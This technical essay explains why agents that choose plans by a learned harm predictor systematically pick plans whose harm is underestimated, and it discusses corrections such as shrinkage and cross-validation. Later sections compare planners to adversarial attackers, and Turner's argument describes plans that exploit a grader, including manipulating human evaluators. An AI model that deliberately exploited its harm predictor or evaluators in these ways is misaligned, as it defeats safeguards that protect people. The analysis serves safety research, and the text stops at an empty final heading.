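# How planning against a learned harm predictor finds the predictor's errors

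## Agents that choose plans with a learned harm predictor

Many robots and software agents decide what to do by proposing several plans, predicting how each would turn out, and carrying out the one with the best predicted outcome. When an action could do damage, part of the prediction is about harm. A learned model often predicts the harm, because nobody can write down a formula for, say, when a held object will start to slip.

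*HiTac-WAM* (2026) describes one such agent, a robot that handles objects by touch as well as sight. At each decision, a network randomly generates several candidate movements, and a check discards those the arm cannot make. The system then predicts how far each remaining movement would advance the task and what the touch sensors would register. From the predicted touch readings, it computes three harm terms: contact at the wrong stage of the task, excessive or lopsided squeezing, and risk of slipping. The controller scales every term to between 0 and 1, subtracts the weighted harm terms from the weighted progress term, and starts to execute the movement with the highest result.

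A *plan*, written *a*, is a sequence of actions, or a text output, that the agent can evaluate before carrying it out. Its *true harm* c(a) is the harm it would cause if executed, which the agent cannot observe in advance. What the agent has is a *harm predictor* ĉ(a), a model trained on labelled examples that estimates c(a). If a* is the plan the agent chooses, the *gap* is

c(a*) − ĉ(a*),

which is positive when the predictor underestimates the harm. The question is whether an agent that searches for plans with low predicted harm tends to end up with a positive gap, even though nobody set out to fool the predictor, and what would shrink it.

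### What the predictor learns from

Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, built a harm predictor for robot arms. Recordings of robots at work rarely contain accidents, so they had to create most of the examples themselves. They took recordings of correct performances, restored the scene at some moment, and altered the next stretch of movement. Some alterations lowered the gripper's target into the table, some widened the grip slightly so that a carried object slipped, and some steered a knife toward a hand. They ran each altered movement, in two simulators and on a real arm, and labelled it risky if an event from a fixed list occurred, such as an unintended contact or a dropped object. This gave them 25,434 labelled stretches of movement, 7,392 of them risky. The network they trained on these data takes the camera views, the robot's state, the proposed movement and a predicted image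 of the outcome, and returns a risk score between 0 and 1.

With labels of this kind, c is 0 or 1, and ĉ can be read as a probability. At a score of 0.05, the gap is 0.95 for a harmful plan and −0.05 for a harmless one. If 5% of the plans with that score are harmful, the gaps average to zero. A single positive gap therefore doesn't show that a predictor is wrong. The relevant measure is the average gap over the plans the agent selects.

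Other harm predictors are trained on different mixtures of data. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to handle an open bag of sweets without spilling them. They collected 1,300 trajectories (1,000 of random motion, 150 of safe grasps and 150 of spills) and marked the visible failures by hand. In *SafePred*, which covers software agents that operate a computer, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about 1,500 examples labeled by larger language models, so the labels are also predictions. Their motivating case is an agent that has to set up a Python project and changes the computer's own Python version. This gets the code running but breaks the package managers and services that depended on the old version.

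The *training distribution* is the mixture of plans from which the labelled examples come. For the two robot arms, it consists of random motion, competent motion and deliberate mistakes. It includes no plans chosen because a predictor had rated them safe.

Most of these predictors combine a *world model*, a learned model that forecasts the results of an agent's planned actions, with a second model that judges the forecast. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, lists ranking, rejection and safety filtering of candidate actions among the uses of such forecasts. Either model can be wrong. Even a classifier that recognises every spill will miss one that the world model fails to forecast. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) gives the example of a route that looks safe only because the learned model mispredicts where it leads.

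### Three rules for choosing

The simplest rule picks the plan with the lowest predicted harm, ĉ(a). The predictor only has to order the plans correctly, and mostly at the safe end. If three plans have true harms of 1, 2 and 3 and the predictor returns 11, 12 and 13, the agent still picks the least harmful one. Designers seldom use the rule alone, because the safest plan is often to do nothing. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) constructs a navigation problem in which a robot can respect both of its spatial constraints forever by standing still. The planner in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) uses the rule as a fallback, ranking candidates by predicted harm whenever too few of them meet the harm limit.

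A second rule trades harm against usefulness. With r(a) for the predicted reward of a plan, the agent maximises

r(a) − λĉ(a),

where λ fixes how much reward a unit of harm cancels. The touch-sensing robot works this way, with a separate weight for each kind of harm. A correct ordering no longer suffices here, because the differences in ĉ between plans must have the right size. Take λ = 2, a plan A with reward 11 and true harm 4, and a plan B with reward 7 and true harm 1. On the true figures B wins, by 5 to 3. A predictor that halves every harm keeps the two plans in the right order and still hands the choice to A, by 7 to 6. Adding 5 to both harms, on the other hand, would change nothing.

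Choosing λ is also difficult. In *Chance-Constrained POMDP Planning with Learned Neural Network Surrogates*, Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues had to vary the penalty from 10 to 1,000 to map what a penalty-based planner could do. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues found that the best weights for one version of a block-pushing task were not the best for another.

That difficulty is one reason to set a limit on predicted harm instead. The agent then maximises r(a) among the plans with ĉ(a) ≤ d, where d is the *acceptance threshold*. Moss and colleagues apply this to aircraft collision avoidance. A network estimates the probability of a near mid-air collision, and the planner looks for the best manoeuvre that keeps the estimate under a bound, with a target of 1%. Chen and colleagues do the same with the proposed actions of a software agent. A *safety filter* enforces the limit on actions proposed by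 another system or a person, blocking or replacing any action predicted to lead to harm. The filter for the bag of sweets can override a human operator who pulls up too sharply.

When an agent rejects plans whose estimated harm exceeds a limit d, an error in the estimate matters only if it puts a plan on the wrong side of d. With d = 0.5, a plan with a true harm of 0.9 and an estimate of 0.6 is still rejected, but a plan with a true harm of 0.51 and an estimate of 0.49 is accepted. The predictor therefore has to be accurate near the limit. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain that reward estimates can be far off and still help an agent improve, provided they rank its options correctly. The agent compares its harm estimate with a fixed number, however, so a slight error can change the decision. Ma and colleagues similarly point out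 that meeting the limit in a learned model does not guarantee meeting it in the real environment.

In practice the penalty and the limit shade into each other. *LS3* (2021) enforces its limits by giving a large negative reward to any trajectory that breaks one. Wu and colleagues start from the limit and turn it into a penalty, by solving

min over λ ≥ 0, max over policies, of E[r − λ(c − d)],

where r and c now stand for total reward and total harm over time. In this scheme λ rises while the estimated harm exceeds d and falls while it is below. If the estimate is below d when the true harm is above it, λ moves in exactly the wrong direction and the penalty weakens when it ought to grow.

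### How agents search for plans

The rules above define the best plan but don't give a method for finding it. Search methods differ in how strongly they optimize against the predictor. The *search budget* measures this as a number of candidates, iterations or gradient steps.

The easiest method is to sample *n* plans, score them all and keep the best. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a robot, generating the candidates by adding random noise to the action the robot would have taken anyway. The paper sets out to fix the problem that the robot executes the best-scoring candidate even if all *n* are unsafe. Some agents also use the scores to revise their proposals. In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a web agent draws several candidate actions, a language model describes the page that would follow from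 each, and a judge model scores the descriptions. If no score reaches a threshold, the proposing model receives the reasons for the low scores and tries again. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent executes the best candidate it has, even if none has reached the threshold.

The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) makes such feedback systematic:

1. Sample a batch of action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution.
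2. Score each sequence with the learned model.
3. Keep the few with the best scores, which practitioners call elites.
4. Move and reshape the distribution to fit the elites, and sample again.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies a version that samples 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds and keeps 30 of them each time. The planner therefore scores 9,000 sequences to produce one plan, which is the mean of the final distribution. To handle a harm limit, step 3 can discard the sequences over the limit before ranking the rest by reward.

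Tian and colleagues also use c and ĉ, but for *task cost*, meaning how far a plan ends from its goal. The search is the same whether the number it minimises represents harm or distance from a goal. But a plan can miss its goal without hurting anyone, so evidence about task cost is only indirect evidence about harm.

If the learned model is differentiable, the agent can dispense with sampling. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, set out the procedure. Start from a random action sequence, run the world model forward, compute the predicted cost of the result, work out how that cost would respond to a small change in each action, and shift all the actions a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each step replaces a with

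a − η∇ĉ(a),

where η is the step size and ∇ĉ(a) is the gradient of the predicted cost with respect to the actions. Here too the cost is distance from a goal, and the paper defines a "model-simulator gap", true cost minus predicted cost, with the same sign as the gap used here.

All of these methods search when the agent has to make a decision, and often repeatedly, since many agents execute only the first few actions of a plan and then plan again from the situation they have reached. An agent can also search in advance, during training. In reinforcement learning, a training algorithm adjusts a *policy*, a network that maps situations to actions, over many thousands of small updates, each of which makes high-scoring actions more likely. When the score includes a penalty from a cost critic (a network that estimates the total future safety cost of an action), each update also pushes the policy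 toward actions with lower estimated cost. The updates therefore search against the same kind of estimate as a planner's iterations do, and the number of updates is the search budget. The finished policy then outputs an action without further search.

### What a false negative rate measures

Developers usually report how well a harm predictor does on a test set, and for safety the natural figure is the *false negative rate*, the share of harmful plans that the predictor accepts as safe. For plans drawn from a distribution P it is

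Pr( ĉ(a) ≤ d given that c(a) > d ), with a drawn from P.

Nakamura and colleagues report figures for a simulated car that has to avoid an obstacle. In 21.7% of the combinations of position and heading they checked, a collision was unavoidable and the predictor rated the situation unsafe. In another 0.3%, a collision was unavoidable but the predictor rated the situation safe. The false negative rate is therefore 0.3 / 22.0, or about 1.4%. The predictor of Shan and colleagues detected 94.3% of the hazards in a benchmark of 300 questions, so its false negative rate there was 5.7%.

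The P in the definition matters because the agent does not choose plans at random. Suppose it has 1,000 candidate plans, 100 of them harmful, and the predictor accepts all the harmless ones and 2 of the harmful ones. The false negative rate is 2%, and a plan drawn at random from the 902 accepted ones would be harmful about once in 450 draws. But the agent takes the accepted plan with the highest reward. If the two missed plans are fast because they pass close to a person, it may well take one of them every time. The 2% rate doesn't rule this out, because it is an average over all the harmful candidates, and the agent executes a single plan chosen for its scores.

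A search can also reach plans outside the test distribution. Agrawal and colleagues point out that gradient descent selects actions only to improve the predicted result, whether or not they resemble the training data, and that small prediction errors then accumulate as the model runs forward. The later rounds of CEM also sample from a distribution that the search has shaped, and a test set of ordinary plans contains few examples from it.

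Developers of safety classifiers know that a predictor can become unreliable on inputs unlike its calibration data. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes deployed classifiers as relying on the assumption that future inputs will resemble those used for calibration. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), statistical guarantees on how many robot failures a detector will catch lose their theoretical backing on tasks outside the calibration data. In both cases the inputs change for reasons unrelated to the predictor's score, whereas an agent searching for a plan uses that score to choose one.

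Developers can get a more relevant estimate of the predictor's errors by measuring them on the plans the agent selects. Singh and colleagues calibrate their safety bound on the actions that the robot's selection procedure chooses, rather than on ordinary candidates. The bound applies to the procedure used during calibration, including the amount of noise used to generate candidates, so a developer who changes the sampling has to calibrate again.

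## Why selection favours plans whose harm is underestimated

A harm predictor can be right on average about every plan and still be too low, on average, about the plan an agent picks. To see why, take an agent that picks the plan with the lowest predicted harm, and write each estimate as

ĉ(a) = c(a) + ε(a),

where ε(a) is an error that averages zero for every plan. The average runs over the errors the predictor might have ended up with, for example if its developers had trained it on another sample of the same size.

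### Ranking plans by a noisy estimate

Let b be the plan that truly does the least harm. The agent picks a*, the plan with the lowest estimate, so ĉ(a*) ≤ ĉ(b). The estimate for b is right on average, so taking averages gives

E[min ĉ] ≤ min c.

The true harm of the chosen plan can't be lower than min c, so the average gap, E[c(a*) − ĉ(a*)], can't be negative. It is zero only if b always has the lowest estimate. Both results hold even if the errors aren't normal, differ in size or depend on one another.

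Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They study business decisions in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate, which is too high on average. The result also applies to an agent that maximises r(a) − λĉ(a). If the agent knows the reward exactly, all the error in a plan's score comes from the harm estimate, so if the chosen plan's score is too high on average, its harm estimate is too low on average.

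The size of the gap depends on how many plans the agent compares. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's simplest example in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. It has three options of equal true value, with independent, normally distributed errors. The highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with 10 options by 1.54. If an agent instead picks the lowest harm estimate among 10 equally harmful plans, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the expected error of the chosen plan is −1.54. For 100 plans it is −2.51, and for 10,000 plans −3.85. Going from 100 plans to 10,000 adds about as much error as going from one plan to seven.

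The gap between predicted and true harm is largest when all the plans are equally harmful, because the choice then depends only on the predictor's errors. When the plans differ, the least harmful one is chosen more often and the gap shrinks, though more slowly than *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) suggested. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that paper's three-option example after a reader found a mistake in the simulation. With neighbouring options one standard deviation of error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 rather than the published 0.22. At two standard deviations it is 0.21 rather than 0.05, even though the best option is chosen 92% of the time.

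Selection favours underestimated plans less when the plans share errors. Suppose two plans are equally harmful, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too low, and the agent will pick a plan with a low estimate if there is one. If both plans always have the same error, the chosen estimate is too low only half the time, and its error averages zero.

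In most searches the plans do differ in harm. Suppose that true harm varies between plans around an average μ with variance τ², that the errors have variance σ², and that both are normal. A plan with a low estimate is then partly safer than average and partly lucky, and the expected share of luck in its apparent advantage, μ − ĉ(a), is

σ² / (σ² + τ²).

With σ = τ = 1, half of the advantage is error. The estimates have a standard deviation of √2, which gives these averages for the chosen plan:

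| Plans compared | Predicted harm below average by | True harm below average by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same split for LLM-based systems that measure several candidate changes and adopt the one with the best result.

Under these assumptions, an agent that compares more plans does less harm, even though the gap in the table grows. Its only mistake is to expect even less harm than it causes. Gelman (2026) makes the same point about the general case in *The optimizer's curse*, arguing that the curse makes the estimate too optimistic but doesn't make the decision worse. So the optimizer's curse by itself doesn't show that longer searches are dangerous. Showing that requires some further condition, such as a reward for harmful plans or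 errors much larger than a normal distribution would produce.

### What shrinkage corrects

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat every estimate with some scepticism before choosing. The designer writes down a prior, meaning a distribution of true harm across plans before any estimates come in, together with a description of how noisy the estimates are. Bayes' rule then gives the expected harm of each plan in light of its estimate. In the normal case this is

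μ + [τ² / (σ² + τ²)] × (ĉ(a) − μ).

Statisticians call the adjustment *shrinkage* because it pulls every estimate toward the average. When σ = τ = 1, it halves each estimate's distance from the average. The estimate for the winner among 100 plans moves from 3.55 below average to 1.77 below, which matches the plan's true expected harm.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains why this correction works for any number of plans. A plan's corrected figure is its average true harm given all the estimates the agent has seen. The agent chooses using those same estimates, so its choice adds no information about their errors, and the gap between the chosen plan's corrected figure and its true harm averages zero.

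If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so an agent that only ranks plans by harm picks the same one. The choice can change when some estimates are noisier than others. Say the average harm is 5 and τ = 1. Plan A has an estimate of 3 with σ = 2, and plan B has an estimate of 4 with σ = 0.5. Shrinkage moves A to 4.6 and B to 4.2, so the agent picks B. Shrinkage also matters to an agent that weighs harm against reward, since smaller differences in estimated harm justify giving up less reward. And if the acceptance threshold is below the average harm, some plans that used to pass will now fail.

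The Bayesian remedy depends on the choice of prior. Ben-Haim challenges it by asking "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability distributions it assumes. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, the remedy's guarantee fails when the assumed prior differs from the real spread of values. A designer who knows little will tend to choose a wide prior, which shrinks the estimates too little and leaves part of the optimizer's curse in place.

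### Searching under a harm limit

A harm limit favours plans whose harm is underestimated, even when the agent searches for reward rather than the lowest harm estimate and considers only one plan. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the example of a change that would make a system worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error. The error averages zero over all measurements, but the change passes only if its measured effect is positive. This occurs about 16% of the time, and in those cases the error averages 1.53 standard deviations. The same arithmetic applies to a plan whose true harm is one standard deviation over the limit.

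Searching for reward adds to this. Suppose that *k* harmful plans have a higher reward than every safe plan, and that the predictor wrongly accepts each of them with probability β, independently of the others. Suppose also that it accepts the best safe plan. The agent then executes a harmful plan unless the predictor rejects all *k*, so the probability of harm is

1 − (1 − β)^k.

With β = 0.1%, the chance that the predictor misses at least one tempting harmful plan is 1% for 10 such plans, 9.5% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 5,000. A predictor that catches 99.9% of harmful plans therefore gives almost no protection when there are 5,000 of them. Reducing that risk to 1% would require a β of about one in 500,000.

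The formula doesn't depend on the number of safe plans, or on the number of harmful plans that offer less reward than the best safe one. If *k* = 0, as it would be for a robot whose fastest route also keeps well clear of people, the agent never executes a harmful plan, even if the predictor misses half of them. The danger comes from tasks in which some harmful plans offer more reward than any safe one, for example because leaving out a precaution saves money.

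A larger search budget usually raises *k* because the search considers more harmful plans. If 100 out of every 1,000 candidates are harmful and beat all the safe plans, a search over 10,000 candidates has *k* = 1,000. The increase need not be proportional, because a longer search also finds better safe plans, which fewer harmful plans will beat.

The risk depends just as much on whether the predictor's errors are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, the predictor accepts all *k* plans or none, and the risk stays at 0.1% however many plans there are. Real cases probably fall between these extremes, because a network tends to give similar scores to similar plans. If 5,000 harmful plans form 100 clusters, and the plans in a cluster always pass or fail together, the risk is 9.5%. A robot that generates its candidates by adding a little noise to one action may in effect test the predictor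 only a few times, fewer than a planner that samples widely.

Correlation also has a drawback. In the perfectly correlated case, 0.1% is an average over many predictors or situations. In the rare situation where the predictor accepts any harmful plan, it accepts all of them, and an agent that meets that situation every day will do the same harm every day.

### Random error and blind spots

The errors discussed so far are *random*, meaning that training on a new sample would give each plan a new error, and averaging over enough samples would cancel the errors out. Other errors remain after retraining. In a blind spot, the predictor's error, averaged over all the samples it might have been trained on, is well below zero. This can happen because the data never include plans of a certain type, because the model's inputs leave out whatever makes those plans harmful, or because the model can't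 represent it.

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two variables, u and v, which each lie between 0 and 1. The true harm of a plan is u + v, and the limit is 1. The predictor sees only v, so its best estimate is v + ½, since u is ½ on average. The error averages zero over randomly chosen plans, and more data would not change the estimate. The designer adds a safety margin of 0.4, which makes the padded estimate at least as high as the true harm for 90% of random plans. The agent may then choose any plan with v up to 0.1.

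If the reward rises with both u and v, the agent always picks v = 0.1 and u = 1, and the true harm is 1.1, which is over the limit. A 99% margin reduces the true harm to 1.01, but the agent still breaks the limit every time. If the reward falls with u instead, the agent picks u = 0 and is always safe. Thind and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no level of coverage of random plans bounds how often the chosen plan breaks the limit.

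When the predictor's errors are random, the agent ends up with a plan whose harm is underestimated only through bad luck. In the two-variable example, a goal that favours something the predictor ignores is enough to cause this. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) makes the general point that when options have different biases, the choice between them depends on bias as well as noise.

A trained network gives the same plan the same score every time, so an agent can't distinguish a random error from a blind spot by scoring the plan twice. Retraining the network on fresh data can reveal the difference, because random errors move to other plans while a blind spot remains. An agent whose search found the blind spot once can find it again, and so can every other agent that uses the same predictor.

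Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that ordinary checks can miss such errors. They analyse decision rules that researchers optimise against a learned model and then evaluate with a model of the same kind. A model that is too simple for the process it describes stays wrong even with unlimited data. A flexible model avoids that problem but needs regularisation, which restrains its predictions to keep it from fitting noise and so biases them in any finite sample. In both cases the bias can be negligible on the historical data but large on the optimised rule's decisions. The model then passes tests of accuracy, stability and calibration even though its estimate for the optimised rule is far too favourable.

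Their simulation of refugee placement in cities used artificial data in which no assignment could raise employment above the level achieved by random assignment. The standard method still estimated gains of around 60%. Because the simulation optimised employment rather than harm, the size of this error is a poor guide to the size of errors in robots or software agents, but the same mechanism can operate wherever an optimiser uses a learned estimate. Evaluating optimised decisions with a model is also common. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that optimised a decision with an estimated model, 53 relied on a model to evaluate the result, and 35 of those used the same model for both steps.

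One defence is to train two predictors on separate data, let the agent choose a plan with one, and estimate that plan's harm with the other. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that the average gap between estimated and actual harm is then zero, provided that the second estimate is unbiased and its errors are independent of the first. This deals with random error, but two predictors that both lack the variable u will both rate the plan with u = 1 as safe. Bastani and colleagues show that splitting the data does not prevent the false gains in their examples.

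Shrinkage fails on unknown blind spots for a related reason. Its strength depends on the size of error the designer expects. Suppose the average harm is 5, τ = 1 and σ = 0.5, so that shrinkage moves each estimate a fifth of the way to the average. A plan in a blind spot has a true harm of 8 and an estimate of 1. Shrinkage raises the estimate to 1.8, which reduces the gap from 7 to 6.2. An ordinary plan with an estimate of 2 moves to 2.6, so the agent still prefers the dangerous plan. The correction is this small because, with σ = 0.5, an error of −7 is 14 standard deviations out, and Bayes' rule gives it almost no probability under the designer's model.

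The calculation changes if the designer knows roughly how common blind spots are. Suppose that 1% of plans lie in one, that these plans have a true harm of 8, and that their estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 5. Ordinary plans very rarely get an estimate as low as 1, so by Bayes' rule a plan with that estimate has a 77% chance of being in a blind spot, and its expected harm is about 6.6. The agent would reject it in favour of almost any ordinary plan. The designer has to know how common blind spots are and what the predictor's estimates look like there, but not where they are. A test set of typical plans may contain too few blind-spot plans to measure their frequency or the estimates they get.

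### How often learned constraints fail

Operations researchers have measured this kind of failure directly, in a field called constraint learning. An engineer wants the cheapest design that meets a requirement but has no formula for the requirement, so the engineer trains a model to approximate it. An optimiser then finds the cheapest design that the model accepts. This is the harm-limit rule, except that it minimises cost instead of maximising reward, and researchers can check with a simulator whether the chosen design really meets the requirement. Zhu and Burer (2024) point out in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* that the chosen design can lie far from the training data and violate the real requirement.

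Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, tested the standard approach on a chemical reactor that has to deliver a minimum flow of product. They trained neural networks and three types of tree-based model on 1,000 simulated operating points, then solved 100 versions of the problem with different costs. They wanted at least 90% of the solutions to meet the true requirement, but no type of model achieved this when used alone.

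Thind and colleagues report failure rates for three systems: the same reactor, a chemical plant with a required output, and a water network that must keep a minimum pressure at every junction. They solved 200 problems in each of five runs per system. Every solution satisfied the learned constraint, but 48.8% of the solutions for the reactor broke the true one, as did 36.6% for the plant and 50.7% for the water network. They had trained the models to err on the side of caution at most training points, so a general optimistic bias can't explain the result. Poor accuracy can't explain it either, because the water network's model accounted for over 99% of the variation in its training data and still had the highest failure rate.

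A safety margin hardly helped. Thind and colleagues set one with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to find a margin large enough for a chosen share of random inputs, here 90%. The margin covered about 90% of random inputs, but the failure rates among the optimiser's solutions only fell to 48.5%, 35.2% and 48.5%. In 6 of the 15 runs, there were more failures with the margin than without it.

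Ovalle and colleagues had proposed a more refined margin, wider where the model is less certain, and it met the 90% target in their tests. Their guarantee assumes that passing the learned constraint is unrelated to whether the margin covers the model's error, both among designs that meet the requirement and among those that don't. Selection can break this assumption. When Thind and colleagues ran the method on their three systems, 33%, 34% and 44% of the solutions failed. They used different models and sets of costs, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that the earlier success depended on the set-up.

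*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026) ranks designs for a power electronics module by predicted mechanical stress instead of holding them to a limit. A learned model predicts the stress in the module's ceramic part. The designs selected for the lowest predicted stress had the most optimistic predictions, which were about a quarter too low.

These studies all concern engineering requirements rather than injuries, and their optimisers solve explicit mathematical problems. But they make it possible to test whether selection itself causes the errors, which is hard to do on a robot. A solution that minimises cost often sits right at the limit, where small errors matter most, so any design there might do as badly. To check this, Thind and colleagues ran a separate experiment on the reactor and the plant, comparing the optimiser's solutions with random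 designs equally close to the limit. In almost every run, the margin covered the optimiser's solutions less often than the random designs, by 12 to 70 percentage points. For one group of solutions, coverage was as low as 17%. They then added a term to the objective that pulled the optimiser toward a fixed design well inside the requirement. As they strengthened the pull, coverage recovered, reaching 100% in 28 of 30 runs.

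## When a planner behaves like an adversary

The optimisers that Thind and colleagues studied exploited errors in the learned models while looking only for cheap designs. Other researchers study such errors because an attacker might look for them on purpose. Tian and colleagues, for example, deliberately searched for an error by adjusting a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. The mosaic is an *adversarial example*, an input found by optimisation on which a model is confidently wrong.

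Tian and colleagues point out that planning has a similar structure. The action sequence corresponds to the image, the goal to the label "cat", and the predicted cost to the classifier's score. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails, and genuine if it succeeds. Applied to harm, this definition makes a plan adversarial if the predictor accepts it, so that ĉ(a) ≤ d, but its true harm c(a) is above d, regardless of anyone's intentions.

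No mosaic of coloured blocks is a cat, so a search for a mosaic that a classifier labels "cat" can succeed only through the classifier's error. A planner searching for plans with low predicted harm can usually also find some that really are harmless. How closely it resembles an attacker depends on which harmless plans are available to it.

### What each search optimises

Write g(a) = c(a) − ĉ(a) for the gap of any plan, chosen or not. An attacker who wants the predictor to be as wrong as possible maximises g(a). A planner that follows the simplest rule minimises

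ĉ(a) = c(a) − g(a).

A planner's score improves by the same amount whether the true harm falls by one unit or the predictor's underestimate grows by one unit. If the planner uses gradients, each step moves the plan in the direction −∇c(a) + ∇g(a), where c(a) is the true harm of plan a and g(a) is the underestimate. The first term reduces the true harm and the second increases the underestimate, but the planner can compute only their sum. An attacker follows ∇g(a) alone. Where small changes to a plan don't change its true harm, ∇c(a) is zero, so the planner and the attacker take the same step. This is more likely late in a search, when the planner has already removed the harm that was easy to remove.

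Suppose an agent has three plans and accepts a predicted harm of up to 0.1:

| Plan | Reward | True harm | Predicted harm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| C | 12 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.52 |

An attacker picks plan B. A planner that minimises predicted harm picks A, which is safe. A planner that maximises reward under the limit picks C, which is harmful, though less so than B. Without C, this planner would also pick A. If A were missing, the planner that minimises predicted harm would pick B, as the attacker does.

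The planner's search finds the same plan as an adversary's only when no safe plan scores as well as the misjudged one. If predicted harm can't go below zero and a safe plan is already predicted to cause zero harm, an error can't give another plan a lower prediction.

For a planner that maximises r(a) − λĉ(a), the condition can be exact. It prefers a harmful plan *h* to a safe plan *s* when

g(h) − g(s) > c(h) − c(s) − [r(h) − r(s)] / λ.

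When a harmful plan offers more reward, a smaller prediction error can lead the planner to choose it. Suppose λ = 10 and the harmful plan has 0.9 more true harm than the safe plan. If it also offers 2 more units of reward, the planner chooses it only if the predictor underestimates its harm relative to the safe plan's by more than 0.7. If it offers 8 more units, an underestimate of just over 0.1 is enough.

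An attacker who wants to do damage will choose the most harmful plan that the predictor accepts. A planner ranks two plans equally if they have the same reward and predicted harm, even if one is actually far more harmful. Against the same predictor, a planner should therefore do less damage on average than the attacker, unless reward rises with true harm.

### Access, budget and permitted inputs

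*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, groups deliberate attacks on robots' trajectory planners by how much access the attacker has to the model. Attackers with full access use the model's gradients to alter trajectories or map data, while those without it query the model repeatedly or use generative models to produce realistic scenarios in which the planner fails.

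A planner can always query its harm predictor, because the predictor is one of its components. A gradient-based planner can also use the predictor's gradients. An outside attacker may face query limits or have to avoid detection, whereas designers want the planner to query the predictor quickly and often.

Attackers and planners are more evenly matched in their search budgets. An attacker can spend weeks on a single input and then use it many times. A planner has less time for each decision but makes many of them. Tian and colleagues used 9,000 sequences per plan, and at that rate an agent that plans 100 times scores 900,000 sequences. However, unlike an attacker, a planner of this kind doesn't learn about the predictor from one search to the next. Training a policy is closer to an attack, since each update builds on the ones before it.

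Attackers and planners also control different things. The attacks in the survey interfere with a robot's perception, predictions or planning algorithm. A planner only chooses the robot's actions and can't alter the camera image. But unless the designer requires those actions to look normal, the planner may settle on a bizarre sequence that an attacker would avoid as too conspicuous.

### Turner's case against optimising a grader

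Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that developers shouldn't build agents whose goal is to find plans that some evaluator rates highly. He calls the evaluator a *grader*, and it could be a learned model, a simulated person or a formula. A harm predictor is a grader for which low scores are good. Turner's usual example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds and chooses plans by a grader's estimate of how many diamonds each would produce.

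An agent with *b* possible actions at each step that plans *H* steps ahead can choose from b^H plans. With 10 actions and 20 steps, this is 10^20 plans. Turner claims that a set this large will contain plans that the grader badly misjudges. If the grader predicts what thoughtful people would conclude about a plan after long study, there may be a sequence of commands that would impair their judgement and make them return an enormous number. If the grader instead counts the diamonds that will exist in a hundred years, a plan might produce diamonds just for that date.

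A larger set of plans contains more good plans as well as more misjudged ones, so its size alone doesn't determine which kind scores highest. Turner argues that selection favours the misjudged ones. An agent that takes the highest-scoring of all possible plans has to score every misjudged plan too, and it will pick one whose inflated score beats the accurate scores of good plans. This is the extreme case of the optimizer's curse. In Turner's view, shrinkage wouldn't prevent it, because such a wide search would also find the plans for which the designer's prior is wrong. He grants that if scores have a maximum, some good plans may reach it, but he expects many bad plans to reach it as well.

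Real planners score only some of the possible plans, such as 9,000 sequences out of 10^20, so whether they find the predictor's errors depends on what guides the search. CEM and gradient descent follow the predicted score, which can lead them to errors that random sampling would almost never find, if the score improves gradually along the way. An isolated error surrounded by plans with bad scores would be hard for either method to find. Turner accepts that the problem depends on the size of the search, and he expects it to be mild for an agent that chooses from a small set of actions.

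The argument also assumes that no grader will be robust enough to withstand the search. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not train a grader that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were somewhat more intelligent. These percentages are forecasts, but experiments on hardened predictors can test the assumption for particular systems. Turner argues that developers can't count on judging a plan being easier than devising one when the agent knows how the grader works and designs plans to exploit it. He concedes that a grader is perfectly robust if it gives a score of 1 to one prescribed plan and 0 to all others. However, it can't help an agent find a plan that the grader's designer couldn't have written down.

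In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He considers it unnecessary because he thinks an agent can pursue a goal without trying to maximise a grader's output.

### The two children

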